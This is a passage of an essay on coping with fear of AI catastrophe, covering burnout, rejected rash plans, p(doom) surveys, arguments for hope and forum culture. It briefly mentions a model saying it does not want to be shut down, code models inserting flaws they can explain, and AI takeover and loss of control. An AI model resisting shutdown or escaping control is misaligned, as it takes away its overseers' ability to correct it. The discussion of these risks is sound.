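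Ruby answered that some people may not be able to contribute yet and that this is all right. They can take time to form their own view and get into a better position, because even the shortest timelines were years long. This advice was easier to follow in 2022. Someone who now shares Kaufman's forecast of great changes by 2028 may not have time to finish a degree first. Full-time jobs in AI safety are also scarce, so many capable people who retrain won't get one.

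The work that pessimists recommend has become less technical. MIRI (2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time, and that it now prioritized public communication and policy. bethhw doubted that she could solve alignment with school mathematics, but she writes for a living, so she might be more useful to a campaign than to a research group. Still, one extra campaigner will usually make very little difference, which may discourage people who need to see results.

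### Working for years without burning out

Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, wrote in July 2022 about people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She argued that how much to give up depends on how long the emergency will last and whether people already know what to do. In her view, skipping meals and sleep makes sense for a few hours, but in an emergency that lasts several years, people will have to live with the effects. People escaping a fire already know they need to run, but solving an open research problem takes curiosity and free time, which are easy to lose in a panic.

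Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, makes a similar argument about activism. She says some volunteers get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and would rather hope that one of their posts goes viral. They tell her she isn't taking the danger seriously, because her strategy takes three to six years. She thinks they are mistaking panic for seriousness. She suspects that many people she knows repeat "3 years" to themselves because they think they only have to hold out until they win or die, and that some are so burnt out that they begin to see an upside to dying.

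One commenter asked Elmore whether this meant that no one should work on the shortest timelines. She asked in reply whether people were really working on them, or just panicking and talking themselves out of anything that would take too long. If nothing useful can be finished in three years, she said, people should do things that take longer. This seems right, although a plan that brings some benefits along the way, as she says hers does, is much safer than one that brings them only at the end.

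Elmore also rejects heroic responsibility, an idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A person who takes heroic responsibility feels responsible for the outcome itself and can't excuse a failure by saying that they did their part or told someone in charge. The idea can stop people from assuming that somebody else will act. But when the outcome is extinction, every hour of rest can feel like letting everyone die. Elmore calls it delusional to think that there must be some way to fix the problem single-handedly. She also admits to having felt, wrongly, that refusing to live normally helped fight the danger.

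Yudkowsky also wrote in "Death with Dignity" that he was taking some time off, having partly burned himself out. He had worked hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50%. He measures progress in bits, each of which doubles the odds of survival. One bit raises the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only about one point if it starts at 1%. So someone who believes the odds are terrible has less reason to wear themselves out than someone who thinks they are even.

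### Rash and unilateral plans

Desperate people may also do harm. Under "Death with Dignity", one commenter suggested reviving strategies that people had rejected as too risky, because "a cornered rat should always fight". Another wanted to set back progress in computer chips by a few years, but conceded under Yudkowsky's questioning that the odds of this saving anyone were low. Yudkowsky replied that they would be doing something bad, that everyone would almost certainly die even if the plan worked, and that it would damage the reputations of the people still looking for a solution.

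Ladish doesn't think playing to your outs justifies carrying out bad plans. A commenter replied that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few readers who took the wrong lesson could outweigh many who took the right one. Ladish accepted the concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

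Well-meant, legal efforts can backfire too. When a reader proposed persuading Elon Musk to take AI risk seriously, someone replied that the community had already done this in 2014. Musk gave $10 million to an organisation working on the risk, but he also helped to found OpenAI, a move that, according to the reply, many people considered one of the most damaging in the field's history.

In the Quick Guide, Ruby warns about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many people can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose twenty people separately consider a harmful plan, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 64%. Ruby therefore asks people with ideas for political action to talk seriously first with others who work on AI risk, who have probably already considered the plan and seen problems with it.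 This matters most for irreversible actions. Writing to a representative or joining a lawful protest is much less risky, because a single letter or protester does little harm if the idea is wrong.

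## Doubting the forecast, and criticism of doom culture

The reader who suspected that the right blogs could make them just as alarmed about hyperinflation worried that the forecast of doom might be far too confident, and that LessWrong might be bad for the people who read it. Critics of what they call doom culture often make both complaints together, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, because people can deliver an accurate forecast in a way that does needless harm.

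### Whether AI risk should change a person's plans

Justis, an EA Forum member who works indirectly on AI risk, argues that most people shouldn't change their life plans because of it. He thinks people are very receptive to the idea that the end is near. Young people asked about having children often mention climate change, as if the world will probably end anyway. Climate change is a real problem but very likely won't end the world, and Justis thinks the people most invested in it have overstated the danger. He suspects that alarm about AI also spreads further than the evidence warrants.

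Justis also argues that long-range prediction is very hard. Charity researchers have found that projects that sound sure to work often fail, and that even careful trials often don't replicate. Forecasts about a century of technology are much harder to check. Justis lists surprises that could upset them, including a world war that cuts off the money for AI research and entertainment so good that innovation slows. He therefore tends to divide by at least five when a detailed argument gives a distant event a 10% chance. Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from AI this century, about 10%, becomes 2%. Justis compares this with the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash (about 1%), of an opioid overdose (1.5%) or of cancer (14%). He doesn't think prospective parents should decide whether to have a child based on the chance that the child will grow up to die of an overdose.

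One commenter had expected Justis to argue that people should keep their plans even if the risk is high, but noticed that he mostly argued that it is low. Justis's method still gives some pessimists a tolerable answer. It reduces a p(doom) of 70% to 14%, about the chance of dying of cancer, although cancer usually comes later in life and doesn't kill everyone else too.

But someone with a p(doom) of 95% has little reason to divide it by five. Yudkowsky thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and dividing its chance by five would cut it from 5% to 1%. Justis concedes that he can't divide every outcome by five, so the rule works only for people who already think of doom as the unusual outcome. Whether doom is the unusual outcome is a large part of what he and the pessimists disagree about.

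### What the surveys found

Surveys can at least show how unusual a very high p(doom) is. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A mean that low is possible only if fewer than one in five answered 90% or more. The survey is now old, and AI has improved greatly since then.

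*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports later answers to the same question from a very different group, an audience at Harvard. They chose from ranges, and their version of the question added the word "unimpeded". Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%. The paper attributes much of the gap from the earlier answers to who chose to attend, along with the changed wording and more than two years of progress in AI. LessWrong readers are also self-selected, so the forum could be full of pessimists even if it never made anyone more pessimistic.

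*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the same question as the researchers. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. A frightened person who asks several chatbots for a second opinion will probably get similar numbers from each. That agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, since the models were trained on much of the same text.

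*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This doesn't imply a high p(doom), since someone who thinks the risk is 5% could easily want to slow down.

Well-known experts disagree even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Some estimates cover only extinction and others include permanent disempowerment, so they aren't strictly comparable.

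In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures sound scientific but aren't backed by data. This is a fair warning against treating 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the true risk is lower, and someone who ignores the number still has to decide how worried to be.

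A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly an American's chance of dying in a given year in their early sixties. People that age usually know they might die soon and still make plans. For a 25-year-old, 1% a year would be about ten times the normal risk, so it's reasonable for young people to find Hubinger's estimate upsetting, even though it is very far from certain death.

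### Reasons for hope about alignment

Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave up finishing his PhD on schedule and moved from Australia to work at Anthropic because he thought the danger was urgent. In January 2023 he published *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, which argues that high confidence in doom is unjustified. Training language models to be helpful, harmless and honest was working better than he had expected, and so was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers had been able to test alignment methods on general-purpose models for only a few years, so he expected much more progress from practical work. He also thought developers could test a model repeatedly during training and stop before it became dangerous, and that if one major lab saw something really frightening, the others would agree to pause.

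Hatfield-Dodds also doubted the "sharp left turn", the idea, associated with Nate Soares, that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. Hatfield-Dodds said the argument relied on an analogy with human evolution, which had none of the foresight or supervision that human researchers provide.

He concluded that any p(doom) between 15% and 95% was consistent with the evidence. He couldn't tell whether alignment would be about as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as getting useful energy from nuclear fusion, or harder still.

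Under *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, a commenter familiar with Soares's work replied that studying today's weaker systems is of limited use, because the deadliest problems will appear when very little time is left. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that the time would be short, perhaps two years with great luck and days or seconds without it, but he expected work done beforehand to be more useful than Soares did.

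LessWrong members also argued in 2023 about whether language models should have lowered everyone's p(doom). One member described a recurring conversation in which someone would say that GPT-4 understands human values quite well, so alignment looks easier than people used to think. A pessimist would answer that they always expected an AI to understand human values and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. The member still thought the models were significant evidence that alignment is easier, but accepted that methods that work on GPT-4 might fail on a much more powerful system.

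Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that code-writing models could explain common security flaws in detail and then put the same flaws into their own code. He used this example to make a hopeful point, that a model which says it doesn't want to be shut down may not act on that. But the example also supports the pessimist, because a model's reassuring statements are equally weak evidence about what it will do.

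Other writers argue for hope without expecting alignment to be easy. *Success without dignity* argues, against Yudkowsky, that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working to prevent one hardly grows. *Have we already lost?* concludes that we haven't, although its author had become more pessimistic since 2024. One consolation it offers is that rapid progress has produced concrete examples of the risks, which are harder to dismiss than abstract arguments.

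### Whether doubt is comforting

Doubts about how capable AI would become now offer less comfort, as the 2026 poster found. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered the following month. Superintelligence may still be a long way off, but the belief that AI can only imitate what it has read is no longer a good reason not to worry.

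Doubts that alignment will fail have held up better, because people may still be able to control a more capable AI. But AI progress has left less time to find out whether they can. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

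This kind of doubt isn't very soothing either. Even the bottom of Hatfield-Dodds's range is about one chance in seven. When a commenter asked which truths he had left out to keep the essay hopeful, he said that hope was an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them. He found a 95% chance of extinction in his lifetime credible, and a p(doom) of 90% more credible than one of 10%. He felt optimistic anyway, partly because he liked the people working on the problem and thought some of their work would help.

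Someone who is convinced they will die within five years may be greatly relieved to learn that most researchers disagree. But the person who asked for help in April 2023 was struggling with uncertainty, and more arguments on either side would probably have made that worse.

### "Here's the exit"

Valentine, who co-founded a workshop organisation with Anna Salamon, thinks that many arguments about AI risk distract people from what is really hurting them. His LessWrong post "Here's the exit" (November 2022, 178 comments) describes people who carry an old emotional pain unrelated to AI. They avoid looking at it, but their bodies stay tense and frightened, so they search for something in the world that would justify the feeling, and the end of the world can justify almost any amount of fear.

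Valentine compares this to alcoholism. He argues that thinking about doom distracts a person from the pain without treating its cause, so they keep doing it. He says he used the fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug" until he realised this in 2020 and tried to quit cold turkey. He advises readers like him to step away, pay attention to their bodies and face the pain directly. In the comments he added that there was basically no point in such people working on AI risk until they had done this, because their work would always be partly a distraction.

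The LessWrong member gjm found this a very plausible explanation of some people's terror, and would have valued a post that said so and helped readers work out whether it applied to them. But gjm objected that Valentine was telling everyone terrified by the prospect of apocalypse that they were living in an illusion, and everyone stressed about AI that they were hallucinating. Two commenters said their inner lives were nothing like Valentine's description, and one added that they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Valentine replied that the post wasn't written for them, or perhaps for most people on the forum. Another reader wished Valentine had made that clear much sooner in the post.

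The alignment researcher Richard Ngo agreed that fear often leads to bad decisions, but thought people could do good work while gradually getting better at handling it. He worried that "process your trauma first" could become just as consuming as AI risk, and another commenter had seen this happen to several friends. Someone who already used similar body-based methods felt awful and helpless after only skimming the essay. Others thought it was a good description. One of them, who still thought AI might kill everyone, said it would have been tremendously good advice for them in the past.

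gjm's version is the more useful one, because it leaves readers to check whether the description fits. A history of similar fears is one thing to look for. One commenter had spent their teens and twenties dreading nuclear war and environmental collapse, and eventually decided that the root of it was a fear of dying. Someone like that may well find another disaster to dread if AI turns out to be safe. A parent who had never worried much before reading *AI 2027* is more likely to be frightened by what it predicts.

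### What forums do to their readers

Another commenter on Valentine's post said that many friends from the community proclaimed the end of the world whenever a new model came out. The commenter thought this had become a competition in which being more worried than everyone else was a sign of being smarter. An EA Forum post on mental health says more broadly that online forums amplify extreme views and that meeting people in person often corrects this. Both accounts are believable, but they are impressions, and self-selection could also explain much of the pessimism.

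An EA Forum member, tcelferact, asked people who post pessimistic material about AI to name something readers can do. One person agreed that writers should be careful about the emotions they stir up, and suggested that moral outrage at AI companies would be more useful than despair, because despair makes people passive. Someone else replied that they cared more about whether the forum helped people find the truth than about how it made them feel.

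Giving an honest forecast and offering readers something to do usually don't conflict. A writer can give a p(doom) of 90% and also mention a campaign that needs volunteers, or link to Scammell and DivineMango's page. They do conflict when a writer doesn't think anything will help. A rule that every post must recommend an action would push that writer to recommend something they don't believe in, and a frightened reader might then spend years on it. It would be better for the writer to admit that they have no suggestions.

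In 2026 a layperson with a computer science degree complained about the coping advice. They thought superintelligence could kill everyone but weren't convinced it would bother to, and they wanted to help persuade the public to take the danger seriously. A post about staying sane as the world ends sounded to them like "a conclusion I'm being asked to accept as settled". They added that they probably wouldn't campaign if they really thought the chance of death was 99.5%, and that they needed to believe the odds could change.

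This is a good criticism of how people write the advice. Taking breaks from the subject and finding company can help someone whose p(doom) is 10%, so writers don't need to start by assuming that everyone will die. The reader's need for odds that can change explains why "Death with Dignity" put them off, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's estimate is too high.

### Why motives don't settle the question

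People can believe something for bad reasons and still be right. One commenter on Valentine's post knew two people who seemed to have an anxiety problem but blamed their distress on the destruction of the environment, so they never sought help for the anxiety. The commenter thought the environmental destruction was also a real problem, but not the cause of their suffering.

Similarly, if therapy cured a LessWrong reader of their dread, that would not change how good Christiano's reasons for expecting a loss of control are. Optimists' motives can be questioned just as easily. Boaz Barak tells young readers that they will be OK, and the fact that he works for OpenAI doesn't make him wrong.

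Motives are still a reason to check a belief more carefully. Violet Hour, an EA Forum member, notes that pessimists often say it would be a huge relief to be wrong. They would presumably be glad if a reasonable forecast of doom failed to come true, but it is less clear that they would be glad to learn the forecast had been unreasonable from the start. As Mowshowitz warned, that is harder to accept for someone who has already made sacrifices because of the forecast.

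Mood can also directly affect someone's estimate of the risk. Justis says the risk feels higher at 3 a.m. after two hours of scrolling through LessWrong, and lower on a nice morning just after coffee. Nothing about AI has changed in between, which is a reason to leave decisions about children or a career until the morning.
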